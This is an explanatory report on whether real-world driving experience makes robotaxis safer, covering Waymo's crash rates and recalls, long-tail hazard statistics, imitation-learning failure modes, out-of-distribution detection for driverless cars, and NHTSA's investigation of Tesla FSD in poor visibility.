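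Storms could bias the comparison in Waymo's favour, but the effect can't be very large. When the company parks its fleet for a flood warning, human drivers keep crashing, and those crashes still count in the benchmark. The US Federal Highway Administration classed about 21% of crashes between 2007 and 2016 as weather-related, meaning that they happened in bad weather or on a slick road. Even if Waymo had avoided every wet or icy mile, which it certainly hasn't, removing 21% of the crashes from the benchmark would only cut its advantage in injury crashes from 82% to about 77%. Waymo's cities are also drier on average than the country as a whole, so the true effect is probably smaller.

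### How well do people cope?

Bad weather is dangerous for human drivers too. According to the Federal Highway Administration, weather-related crashes killed nearly 5,000 people and injured more than 400,000 a year in the same decade. Rain was falling in 46% of those crashes, and snow or sleet in 18%. Crashes in work zones killed roughly 900 people a year in the early 2020s.

Those numbers are large, but they cover trillions of miles of driving. At 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, an American who drives 13,000 miles a year averages about 23 years between police-reported crashes. That rate includes driving in blizzards, through roadworks and on unmapped country lanes, and people achieve it with a tiny fraction of Waymo's mileage. A new driver may have only a few thousand miles of practice before their first winter.

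The official figures still don't show whether Waymo's cars handle closures and floods worse than people do. Calculating a rate for human drivers would require knowing how many miles they drive in heavy rain, or how many work zones they pass. Police have no record of most drivers who enter a coned-off lane and leave without hitting anything. Waymo's 24 entries look bad compared with what a careful driver would do, but nobody has measured how often ordinary drivers do the same.

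### Why raw crash counts mislead

A growing fleet will usually have more crashes even as it gets safer. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that automated vehicles in the United States had 9.4 reported incidents per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025, while their mileage grew about 3.3-fold. By these figures, the number of incidents nearly doubled, but the rate per mile fell by more than 40%.

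That rate is rough. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so the estimate scales up Waymo's miles by guessing that they make up between 49% and 68% of the national total. Some of the fall may also come from a 2025 change in NHTSA's reporting rules. Before then, according to IIHS, companies had to log even trivial incidents, such as scraping the underside of a car on the way into a parking lot.

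Crash counts also mislead when people use them to compare cities. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) lists 648 Waymo crashes between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles. San Francisco had 254 of them and Phoenix 134, even though the cars drove more miles in Phoenix. Per million miles, the rates were about 7.0 and 2.9. Phoenix's lower rate probably reflects easier driving conditions rather than Waymo's longer experience in the city, where it opened to the public in 2020. Human drivers also have far fewer injury crashes there, at 1.95 per million miles against 6.71 in San Francisco.

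*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. The method covers every company that files reports with NHTSA, but it doesn't measure how often any of them crash. Waymo's figures show how the mix can mislead without crash rates. Rear-end collisions make up about 17% of the injury crashes in the human benchmark and 48% of Waymo's, yet Waymo has about half as many of these crashes per mile as human drivers do. Their share is larger because Waymo's rate of other crashes is even further below the human rate.

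### How much of the gain comes from experience?

A low crash rate doesn't show that experience produced it, because Waymo's cars had other advantages from the start. Their driving isn't impaired by alcohol, texting or fatigue, and they have lidar and a view in every direction. A crash rate that fell as the cars drove more miles would be better evidence that experience helped.

The public record shows surprisingly little improvement with experience. Over the first 7.1 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, according to an earlier study that *Where ADS Crashes Differ* summarises. After 271.3 million miles, the figure is 82%. These similar figures may conceal some improvement, because Waymo moved into new cities and changed how it calculates the benchmark, and the early figure came from few crashes. There may also be less room to improve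 because other drivers cause so many of the remaining collisions. Waymo mostly pools its results across software releases, so outsiders can't see whether each version is safer than the last.

Driverless miles are an imperfect measure of experience because the software had already learned from years of supervised driving and simulation. A cleaner test is to train otherwise similar models on different amounts of data and computing and compare the results. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) did this at Waymo in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, using 447,000 hours of driving, or 5.6 million miles, all with human safety drivers in control.

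Each model received five seconds of a scene, in the form of road lines, traffic lights and the positions of other road users. It then predicted how up to eight of them would move over the next 11 seconds. It did this one small movement at a time, much as a language model writes one word at a time. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models, the largest of them about 130 times the size of the smallest. They scored each with a loss, which is high when a model gave a low probability to what the road users went on to do. The best loss *L* for a given amount of computing *C* followed

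*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *L*∞

where *a*, *b* and *L*∞ are constants fitted to the results, and *b* is negative. More computing shrinks the first term but not *L*∞, which acts as a floor. To make the best use of ten times as much computing, the fit calls for about 2.8 times as much data and a model about 4.3 times as large.

With a curve like this, performance improves steadily, but each equal gain takes more computing and data than the last. If *b* were −0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, halving the part of the loss above the floor would take about 1,000 times as much computing and 21 times as much data.

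The team also tested how well the models could drive, not just predict, in 30-second closed-loop simulations. A run counted as a failure if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. As training increased, failures fell along a similar curve, again towards a floor. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that they tested too narrow a range of computing to establish a law for these driving results. They also suspect that the floor may partly result from limited data, overlapping examples and simplified inputs, in which case better training could lower it.

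Models can learn to drive partly by watching other vehicles. When the team removed the recording car's own movements from the training data, the models still learned from the surrounding traffic to predict how that car would move. Ten miles of watching traffic were worth two or three miles of demonstrations by the recording car. All of the footage came from Waymo's own cars, though, so footage from other sources might be worth less.

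The study supports the view that more real-world experience improves driving on average, but it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar conditions. The training data included construction zones and road closures, but the results combine all the scenes, so they could improve even if a model got much better at ordinary junctions and hardly better at closures. The models also received clean position data instead of raw sensor data, so the study can't show whether experience helps a car see through snow. Baniodeh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zheng and others, using 30,000 hours of driving, in which adding more examples of rare scenarios brought significant gains. That suggests the kind of driving matters at least as much as the amount.

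In everyday city driving, Waymo's whole system probably prevents about four in five of the injury crashes that average human drivers would have had. Not all of that reduction comes from real-world experience, and the share that does is unknown. No company has published figures that would show whether, or by how much, experience has reduced failures around closed freeway lanes or in floods and snow.

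## Why does more experience not remove the failures?

Waymo's cars still fail after hundreds of millions of miles, even though engineers can respond to one car's mistake by correcting the software in every car the company owns. Researchers have proposed several reasons, and Waymo's recall filings point to another. More driving would help with some of these causes but not others.

### The long tail

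Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon, warned in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that a company might never reach acceptable safety by driving until something fails, fixing the problem and repeating the process. There may be so many kinds of rare surprise that learning to handle them one at a time barely reduces the number left.

Two simplified worlds show how much depends on the number of kinds of hazard. In both, a car meets a hazard it can't handle once every 10,000 miles on average. The first world has 100 kinds, each turning up once per million miles, and the second has 100,000 kinds, each turning up once per billion miles. Suppose engineers fix each kind perfectly, in every car, the first time any car meets it.

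If a kind of hazard occurs at random at a rate of λ per mile, the chance that the fleet hasn't met it after *m* miles is exp(−λ*m*). All the kinds in each world are equally common, so this is also the share of the total hazard that remains. The table shows this share after 10 million miles.

| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Average encounters with each kind | 10 | 0.01 |
| Kinds met and fixed | about 100 | about 995 |
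| Share of the hazard left | 0.005% | 99% |
| Miles between unhandled hazards | about 220 million | about 10,100 |

In the second world, engineers would have made ten times as many repairs, but passengers would notice no difference. After 300 million miles, roughly Waymo's total so far, 74% of the hazard would remain. Removing half of the original hazard would take about 690 million miles. Real roads mix common hazards with rare ones, so early fixes reduce the danger a lot and later fixes reduce it less and less.

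There can be so many kinds of rare situations because ordinary things combine in unusual ways, as they do in work zones. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round.

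A company can estimate how much it has yet to meet without knowing how many kinds exist. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good worked out that the chance that the next surprise is of a new kind is roughly

*P*(new) ≈ *N*₁ / *N*

where *N* is the number of surprises so far and *N*₁ is the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once. If most surprises have happened only once, there are probably many more that haven't happened yet. In 10 million miles, each world produces about 1,000 surprises. In the first, almost every kind has turned up several times, so *N*₁ is close to zero and the next surprise will almost certainly be a familiar one. In the second, about 990 of the 1,000 are one-offs, so the next has a 99% chance of being new.

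To use this formula, a company has to count every encounter with a hazard, including hazards its cars now handle, because those no longer show up as failures. It also has to decide how broadly to define each kind of hazard. A second coned-off lane is a repeat if all coned-off lanes count as one kind, but it may be new if each layout counts as its own kind.

The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't tell us which world is closer to real roads. No company has published the counts that would.

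### Why rare events are hard to learn from

In the two worlds, by assumption, one encounter is enough for a perfect fix. But Liu and Feng (2022) argue in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that a network may learn very little from a rare event in its training data.

A network learns through many small adjustments. For each training scene, a computer calculates the adjustment that would improve the network's score, and it then applies the average over a batch of scenes. Liu and Feng consider a case where only a fraction ρ of scenes bears on safety. The adjustments from all the other scenes cancel out on average, but in any one batch they add noise. Under these conditions, Liu and Feng prove that

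σ₁² ≥ σ₂² / ρ

Here σ₁² is the variance of a single scene's adjustment when every scene counts, and σ₂² is the variance when the computer sets the irrelevant scenes' adjustments to zero. Averaging over *n* scenes divides either variance by *n*. Ordinary training therefore needs at least 1/ρ times as many scenes to get an equally reliable adjustment, or at least a million times as many if one scene in a million is relevant.

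Training only on the relevant scenes could help, but these are hard to pick out. The network has to learn from both crashes and near misses, where the car did the right thing. Much of the recording before a crash may also be useless, since nothing dangerous has happened yet.

The proof assumes that irrelevant scenes produce adjustments about as large as relevant ones. Liu and Feng defend this assumption mainly for the start of training, when the network's settings are random. A network that already drives well on empty roads should need little adjustment from those scenes, so the noise they add probably shrinks as training goes on.

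Liu and Feng also wrote in 2022 that self-driving cars were still significantly less safe than human drivers. Waymo's record since then shows that this is no longer true of its cars, at least on city streets. The human drivers in Waymo's benchmark have an injury crash only about once per 265,000 miles, yet Waymo's cars have learned to avoid most such crashes. The curse of rarity may well slow learning about much rarer events, but nobody outside the companies can measure by how much.

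### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A network can also learn shortcuts from scenes it has processed thousands of times. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data for a reason that doesn't hold elsewhere. Koopman's team found an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training data apparently included no rain or construction zones, where people often wear yellow, so treating anything yellow as a road sign had worked in training.

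Shortcuts are a particular problem in imitation learning, where a network learns to copy recordings of human drivers. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that films both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light almost perfectly matches the driver's braking, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. When the network drives by itself and a pedestrian steps out, the light is off because nobody has braked yet, so the car doesn't brake. An identical network that never saw the dashboard has to learn to respond to the pedestrian instead, and it drives well.

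Removing the dashboard from the image doesn't solve the problem, because the car's recent movements reveal the same information. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes networks that learn to repeat their previous action. Suppose a human driver waits 30 seconds at a red light, and the network makes ten decisions a second. In 299 of those 300 decisions, the right answer is to do the same as before, so a network that always repeats itself is right 99.7% of the time but never moves when the light turns green.

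de Haan and colleagues draw attention to an experiment by Wang and others in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. One network received the car's recent path and another did not. The network with the extra information was better at predicting what human drivers did in recordings it hadn't trained on. But when each network drove, the one with the extra information covered only a little over half the distance and needed more than twice as many interventions. It also had nearly twice as many collisions, though those counts varied so much between runs that they mean little by themselves.

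More recordings of the same sort don't reliably help, because the misleading pattern is in all of them. In simpler games and control tasks, de Haan and colleagues showed some networks the previous action. These networks either needed many more demonstrations to match networks that weren't shown it, or never matched them. Breaking the pattern on purpose does help, for example by switching on the brake light when nobody is braking and asking an expert what to do.

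There is strong evidence that shortcuts exist, and *GABRIL* (2025), which uses recordings of where people look to guide a network's attention, still treats causal confusion as a common problem. It is much less certain that shortcuts cause robotaxi failures, because these experiments used research networks that did little except imitate, and Waymo has not publicly traced any of its recalls to a shortcut. A company's network could still have a shortcut without the company knowing, because a network with a shortcut may score better on recorded driving than one without.

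### How one mistake leads to the next

When a network copies human drivers, its errors can compound, because each mistake takes the car further from the positions in its training data.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if a network makes a mistake with probability ε at each step along the expert's route, it can make an average of up to *T*²ε mistakes over *T* steps of driving on its own.

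Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second, takes 30 seconds to pass a work zone, and has a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake at each decision. If its mistakes didn't affect what it met next, it would average 0.03 mistakes per work zone. In the worst case, the 3% chance of a first mistake becomes a 3% chance of up to 300 mistakes, so the average could be as high as 9. Doubling the length of the work zone doubles the average when mistakes don't affect what comes next, but quadruples the worst-case average.

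The worst case applies to a car that can't recover from its mistakes. If it can return to a normal position within a few steps, its mistakes grow only in proportion to the length of the drive. Ross and colleagues' remedy, called DAgger, teaches this kind of recovery. The network drives, an expert labels what it should have done in each situation, and these examples are added to the training data. DAgger worked in tests on a racing game and *Super Mario Bros.* Such examples are harder to collect on real roads, because no company should let a car make mistakes among road workers to get them. Simulation and human safety drivers are partial substitutes.

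Compounding error has the strongest mathematical support of these causes, but it also has a well-known remedy, so it probably explains few of a modern robotaxi's failures. It may still matter in closed lanes, where human drivers rarely go. The Straits Times reported that Waymo's latest freeway recall covers cars that enter a closed lane and keep driving in it. Compounding error could explain this, but so could a failure to recognise the closure, and we can't tell from the public record which is right.

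### When two sensible rules conflict

Waymo's software had two reasonable rules that conflicted around school buses. One required the car to stay stopped for a school bus whose red lights were flashing or whose stop arm was out. The other required it to avoid getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped or was stopping for a bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to get out of the way, while children might still have been crossing.

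The rule about priority vehicles already existed. The trouble began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. Waymo deployed it widely in mid-September, and the first known incident happened on 22 September. There were no collisions, but the cars received 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November. Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November and decided on 2 December to recall 3,067 vehicles.

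School buses are common, and this behaviour appeared only after the August release. More recordings of buses might have helped, but the fault Waymo describes was in which rule took priority. Koopman would call this an edge case, because he defines one as anything underrepresented in the training data and says that any mistake without an equipment fault is one by definition, but that definition is too broad to be useful here.

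Engineers can't easily check for every such conflict in advance. A system with 50 rules has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and many conflicts appear only when a particular prediction triggers the conflicting rules at once. Driving reveals these conflicts, but each software release can create new ones, so miles driven with the July software were only partial evidence of how the September software would behave.

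This is the best-documented cause of an actual robotaxi failure, because Waymo itself traced the behaviour. It is only one case, but the ranking fault Waymo suspected on closed freeway lanes may be similar.

### Do fixes carry over to new cases?

Waymo has announced at least eight recalls since the start of 2024. KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* describes the first two, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes the third.

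| Recall | What went wrong | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Mispredicted the movement of a towed vehicle | 444 |
| Later in 2024 | Hit a wooden utility pole | more than 670 |
| May 2025 | Hit gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 |
| December 2025 | Passed stopped school buses | 3,067 |
| May 2026 | Drove into floodwater | 3,791 |
| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | 3,871 |
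| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 |
| November 2026 | Moved off despite an officer's hand signal | 4,488 |

The Good–Turing formula gives a rough estimate of the chance that the next recall will involve a new kind of failure. If the two freeway recalls are one kind and the other six are all different, six of the eight recalls are the only ones of their kind, so the chance is about 75%. Grouping the pole, gates and chains together as collisions with fixed objects lowers it to 50%. Eight recalls are far too few for a precise estimate, and successful fixes prevent repeats, which makes the list look more varied than the hazards are. Still, the list is more like the second world than the first.

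Waymo's fix for collisions with gates and chains seems to have lasted. The company knew of 16 such collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. The last happened on 11 December 2024, while Waymo was installing new software across its fleet. It finished on 26 December and said the software had "significantly reduced the likelihood" of more collisions. Waymo has not recalled its cars for gates or chains since, although it could have had occasional collisions without filing another recall.

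The school-bus fix has a worse record. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations by early December 2025, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The count was 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*, and another car passed a bus on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

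At least one of the later violations had a different cause. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had active signals, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The November update may have worked as intended here, since the car stayed stopped until it received that answer.

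NHTSA opened a review of the repair on 9 November 2026 because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is somewhat encouraging, because the period includes the first months of a new school year and the fleet has grown. But the period also includes the summer holidays, and a car can illegally pass a school bus without receiving a citation.

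Fixing one kind of failure may not prevent similar ones. Gates, chains, cones and ramp-closure signs all mean that a way is closed. If the 2024 repair had enabled the software to apply that general idea, it should have helped on the freeways in 2026, yet cars still drove past signs and between cones. The repair may only have enabled the cars to avoid gates.

The recall over hand signals raises a similar doubt. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the collision behind it happened on 8 May 2026, when a car lost sight of an officer and moved off. That was six months after the school-bus update. In both cases the car stopped correctly but didn't wait until it was free to go. One car gave priority to another rule and the other lost sight of the officer, so an engineer might not expect one repair to fix both. But a learner driver who understood waiting for permission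 in one situation would probably apply it in the other.

Koopman doubts that retraining always fixes even the reported case, and cites a *Wired* article from March 2026 about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for buses. He speculates that end-to-end training is the cause, because it is hard to work out which examples will remove an unwanted behavior from a large network. The recalls suggest that Waymo's fixes often help with the reported case, though sometimes incompletely, and there is little public evidence that they help much in other cases.

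### One software version on every car

Human drivers make different mistakes because they have different habits and experience, but cars running the same software tend to repeat each other's.

Suppose 1,000 human drivers pass a confusing lane closure, and each independently has a 1% chance of driving into it. About ten will do so, and rarely more than 20. Now suppose a fleet of 1,000 identical self-driving cars also fails 1% of the time, but whether a car fails depends entirely on the closure's layout. All 1,000 cars will drive into one closure in 100, and none will drive into the others. The average is still ten cars per closure, but the worst case is 1,000. Real fleets fall between these extremes because traffic, light and position vary from car to car. The seven Waymo cars that entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on 18 May fit this pattern of shared failures.

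Because the cars share one software version, a new fault can also reach the whole fleet within weeks, as the school-bus fault did in September 2025. According to Rivers, both November 2026 recalls covered every driverless car Waymo had.

Many cars in a fleet can also fail at once when something affects a whole city. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stalled at dead traffic lights and blocked streets, according to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*. People had to retrieve at least 63 of them by hand, and one emergency vehicle lost 40 minutes. A remote worker can help a single car that hesitates at a dark junction, but Koopman warns that companies need enough remote staff for a surge of such calls. Waymo had about 70 on duty at a time in February 2026, so if 300 cars had asked for help at once, there would have been more than four cars for each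 worker.

Running the same software in every car also makes repairs fast. Waymo installed the school-bus update in all 3,067 cars in 12 days, whereas nobody could retrain 3,000 human drivers that quickly. Sharing one version therefore helps when engineers find a fault before it does harm, but it also means that an undiscovered fault can make many cars fail on the same morning.

### Could the tail be thin enough?

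The most optimistic reply to Koopman is that the remaining hazards together cause little harm. Waymo's crash statistics include every injury crash on the streets they cover, whether or not the cause was familiar. If unfamiliar events were injuring many people there, the total couldn't be 82% below the human benchmark.

This is a good argument about injuries in ordinary city driving, but it is weaker for deaths. Liu and Feng cite a rate of about one fatal crash per 100 million miles for human drivers. At that rate, only about three would be expected in 300 million miles. A kind of event that kills someone once per billion miles could easily be missing from the record so far. The argument also doesn't apply to freeways or snow, where cars face hazards that the city figures don't include.

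Fleets have a real advantage over human drivers because their cars share every lesson, while each person has to start from nothing. The two worlds already include this advantage, since every car in them learns perfectly from every other car's first encounter. Even so, 99% of the hazard in the second world remains after 10 million miles.

The strongest counterargument is that modern networks learn concepts as well as individual cases. Suppose the 100,000 kinds of hazard belong to 100 families of 1,000, and fixing one member of a family fixes them all. If the fleet meets some member of each family once per million miles, 10 million miles are enough to remove nearly all the hazard. If each fix covers only 100 kinds, 37% of the hazard remains after the same distance. How quickly experience removes the hazard therefore depends on how well the software generalises as well as on what is on the roads.

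Human drivers can use general knowledge to handle unfamiliar scenes. Koopman once slowed down because something seemed odd about a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash too thin for him to see. If he had driven between them, he would have caught the leash and dragged the dog along. He had presumably never encountered such a scene, but he knew enough about dogs to be suspicious.

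Koopman accepts that a company needs to catch only enough edge cases to leave an acceptable risk, not all of them. He thinks reaching that point is at least a decade away, if it is possible at all, partly because the world keeps changing and producing new ones. His timescale is a judgement rather than a calculation, and it would be too long if someone built a system that learned concepts as well as people do.

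### What data would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a count of every hazard Waymo's cars meet, sorted into kinds by rules that someone outside the company set in advance. If the share of hazards that are of a new kind falls towards zero as the cars drive more miles, the tail is thin. If that share is still high after another few hundred million miles, Koopman is right about the tail, and the case for treating more driving as the main remedy is weak.

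That count wouldn't measure how well fixes generalise. For that, Waymo would have to publish how often its cars met each hazard and how often they failed, before and after each fix, for both the reported case and similar ones. For example, if the cars also got better at waiting for crossing guards with hand-held stop signs after the school-bus update, that would suggest the software had learned a concept. Waymo would have to report the figures separately for each software release, because an average across releases could hide a new fault like the one in August 2025.

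Waymo probably has much of this already. Its engineers found the school-bus fault in October 2025 while analysing a rise in how often its cars passed stopped buses. Its Safety Board looked at how often human drivers do the same before it decided on the recall. The company's filing does not give either rate.

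## Can a car tell that it is out of its depth?

Self-driving cars will keep meeting situations that their software hasn't learned to handle, however many miles they cover. The outcome then depends partly on whether the software detects the problem. If it does, the car can slow down, ask a remote worker for advice or stop. Otherwise it carries on as normal, as Waymo's cars did when they drove past the ramp-closure signs in Phoenix.

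Engineers usually use out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which measures how far a scene lies from the training data. They want to know whether the car's next decision is likely to be wrong, and unfamiliarity is only a clue to that. A horse and cart may be easy to drive around even if the training data contained none, and a car can misread an ordinary row of cones.

### Measuring unfamiliarity

The method that needs the least extra computation uses confidence scores that the network already produces. A typical classifier gives an object one score for each class it has learned, and a function called softmax turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100. Softmax raises the number *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total. If an object scores 4 for "cone", 1 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "vehicle", softmax gives "cone" about 94%. Engineers could,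 for example, make the car slow down whenever the top percentage falls below 70%.

This method is weak because softmax only compares the known classes with each other. Scores of −6, −9 and −10 might mean that the object looks like none of the three, but softmax still gives "cone" 94% because the gaps between the scores are the same as before. Using the raw scores avoids this problem, but ordinary training doesn't ensure that unknown objects get low scores.

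A second method compares several networks. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained a group of networks to imitate the same expert driver, giving each one a different random start and a different random sample of the recordings. For a scene *x* and a possible path *y*, network *k* estimates *q*ₖ(*y*|*x*), the likelihood that the expert would drive that way. The measure of unfamiliarity is the variance of the networks' answers:

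*u*(*y*) = Varₖ[log *q*ₖ(*y*|*x*)]

On a familiar street, three networks might rate a path at −2.0, −2.1 and −1.9, with a variance of less than 0.01. At an unfamiliar junction, their training has not forced them to agree, so they might rate a path at −1, −6 and −3, with a variance of about 4.2.

The ratings can also help the car choose a path. Suppose all three networks rate a second path at −4. The first path has the better average, but one network's rating implies that an expert would be very unlikely to take it. A cautious planner can compare the paths by their lowest ratings and choose the second.

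Disagreement between networks gives no warning when they all make the same mistake. This may happen when networks trained on the same recordings learn the same shortcut, such as treating anything yellow as a road sign. Running several large networks also takes more computing power in the car.

A third method uses the long list of numbers, called features, that a network computes for each scene. The software measures how far a new scene's features are from those of the training scenes. A common version divides each difference by the amount that feature normally varies, so a difference of 6 counts as large if the feature usually varies by 2 and small if it usually varies by 12. In *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, Sikar (2024) used a small image-recognition experiment to argue that a system should stop or hand over control once the distance passes a measured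 limit, because the system can't be expected to stay accurate beyond it.

Distance works only if the features record what is new about the scene. A network that never had to distinguish a road worker holding a stop sign from a pedestrian waiting to cross may give the two nearly identical features. The distance would then be small, and the car would mistake the worker for a pedestrian without any warning.

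The last common method is to train a network to compress images into a few numbers and rebuild them. The network should rebuild familiar scenes well and strange ones badly, so a large error is treated as a warning. A related approach estimates how likely an image is, given the training images. Both can fail in fog, because a plain grey image is easy to rebuild even though it shows almost nothing a driver could use.

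### A test on hills and roundabouts

Filos and colleagues tested their group of networks in CARLA, a driving simulator. The networks learned from an automatic driver in one simulated town and then had to handle hills, roundabouts and turns that weren't right angles, which that town didn't have. The table shows how often each method reached its destination without an accident or a traffic violation.

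| Method | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Several networks, average rating | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Several networks, lowest rating | 87% | 88% | 42% |

Using several networks helped on hills and roundabouts. On unusual turns, the results varied so much between runs that the improvement may be due to chance. Even the best method failed on more than half of its roundabout runs, so spotting an unfamiliar scene is easier than driving through it.

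To test the warning, the team collected 50 scenes per method that ended in a crash and recorded the measure of unfamiliarity four seconds before impact. Disagreement among the networks was a useful warning, but the likelihood from a single network was not, because a network that had never been trained on roundabouts could still assign a high likelihood to a disastrous path.

In a further version, the car asked the expert what to do whenever disagreement passed a threshold, and learned from the answer immediately. Its success rate on the hardest tasks rose as it received more answers. But Filos and colleagues warn that this kind of learning needs many examples and can erase older skills. Their expert was a program that answered at once, whereas a remote worker may take minutes to reply.

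### Choosing when to sound the alarm

Each of these methods produces a number, and engineers have to choose the threshold at which the car reacts. A lower threshold catches more real problems but causes more false alarms. Filos and colleagues set theirs by deciding in advance what share of dangerous scenes they would accept missing.

Real problems are rare, which makes the choice harder. Let π be the share of scenes that the software can't handle, *d* the share of those that set off the alarm, and *f* the share of ordinary scenes that also set it off. Then

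share of alarms that are real = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

Suppose one mile in 10,000 contains something the software can't handle, so a million miles include 100 difficult ones. Suppose also that the detector's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for ordinary miles and on 3 for difficult ones.

| Threshold | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
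|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84 | 16 | about 22,700 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | about 1,350 | 3.6% |
| 4 | 16 | 84 | about 32 | 33% |

This imaginary detector would do very well in a laboratory test, scoring a difficult mile higher than an ordinary one 98% of the time. But on the road, it would either miss half the problems or raise at least 27 false alarms for each one it caught.

Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 catches 34 more problems but adds about 21,400 false alarms. That is worthwhile only if a missed problem is more than about 600 times as bad as a false alarm. A missed problem may well be that much worse if the car responds to an alarm by slowing down for a few seconds. If it responds by stopping in traffic, the false alarms could cause more crashes than the detector prevents. It therefore makes sense to use several thresholds, with a mild response at a low one and a drastic response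 only at a high one.

A car can also wait to see whether the alarm persists. Ten odd camera frames in a row are more likely to indicate a real problem than a single one, which may be caused by a reflection. But at 65 miles an hour the car travels 29 metres for every second it waits.

No detector can avoid all of these trade-offs. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang and colleagues proved that if unfamiliar inputs can be anything, no learning method is guaranteed to approach the best possible detector, however many familiar examples it gets. One obstacle is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look the same. For example, a row of cones that closes a lane can look exactly like a row that a crew forgot to collect, and a detector must treat identical images the same way. Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can be learned under narrower conditions, so it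 is important to define the task carefully.

The benchmark SegmentMeIfYouCan (2021) shows one way to narrow the question. In one task, software must mark the parts of a photograph showing any kind of object missing from its training classes. In the other, it must mark anything lying on the road ahead, familiar or not. The second task is often closer to what a car needs, because the car can avoid a mattress without identifying it. Neither task helps much with closed lanes, which a car can enter without hitting anything.

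### Tesla's warnings in fog and glare

A car can also monitor its own sensors using degradation detection, software that checks whether they can still detect their surroundings well enough. In a driverless car, this software can trigger a stop. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is driver assistance, so its software has to warn a human who may have stopped paying attention.

Tesla created its degradation detection system in mid-2021, when it began to remove radar and rely on cameras alone. On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using FSD was in a fatal crash. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* identifies the car as a 2021 Model Y and the victim as a pedestrian. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla reported the crash to the agency on 27 June 2024 and started work on an update to the detection system the next day.

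NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation of Tesla's FSD (PE24031) in October 2024 after four crashes. It covered about 2.4 million vehicles. On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis (EA26002), which covers 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA must complete this step before it can seek a recall, according to *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026).

By then the agency had linked poor visibility to nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. According to NHTSA's opening paper for the engineering analysis (2026), the system had failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or had given no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

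A warning just before impact is of little use. A driver at 65 miles an hour who takes two seconds to look up and start braking needs about 120 metres to stop on a dry road. At that speed the car covers 120 metres in about four seconds, so the driver needs at least that much warning to stop before hitting a stationary obstacle.

Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. The update probably wouldn't have changed the other six, and Tesla did not claim it would have prevented the three. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla had also said in April 2025 that a new technique, "direct photon-counting", eliminated the problem of glare. The technique would not help in fog or dust, where light from the road ahead never reaches the camera clearly.

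These crashes can't show how often the detection system works. NHTSA searched for crashes, so its sample excludes every drive on which a timely warning prevented one. The count may also be too low, because Tesla told the agency that limits in its data kept it from identifying all the crashes in a uniform way. The agency was looking at six more recent incidents when it opened the engineering analysis.

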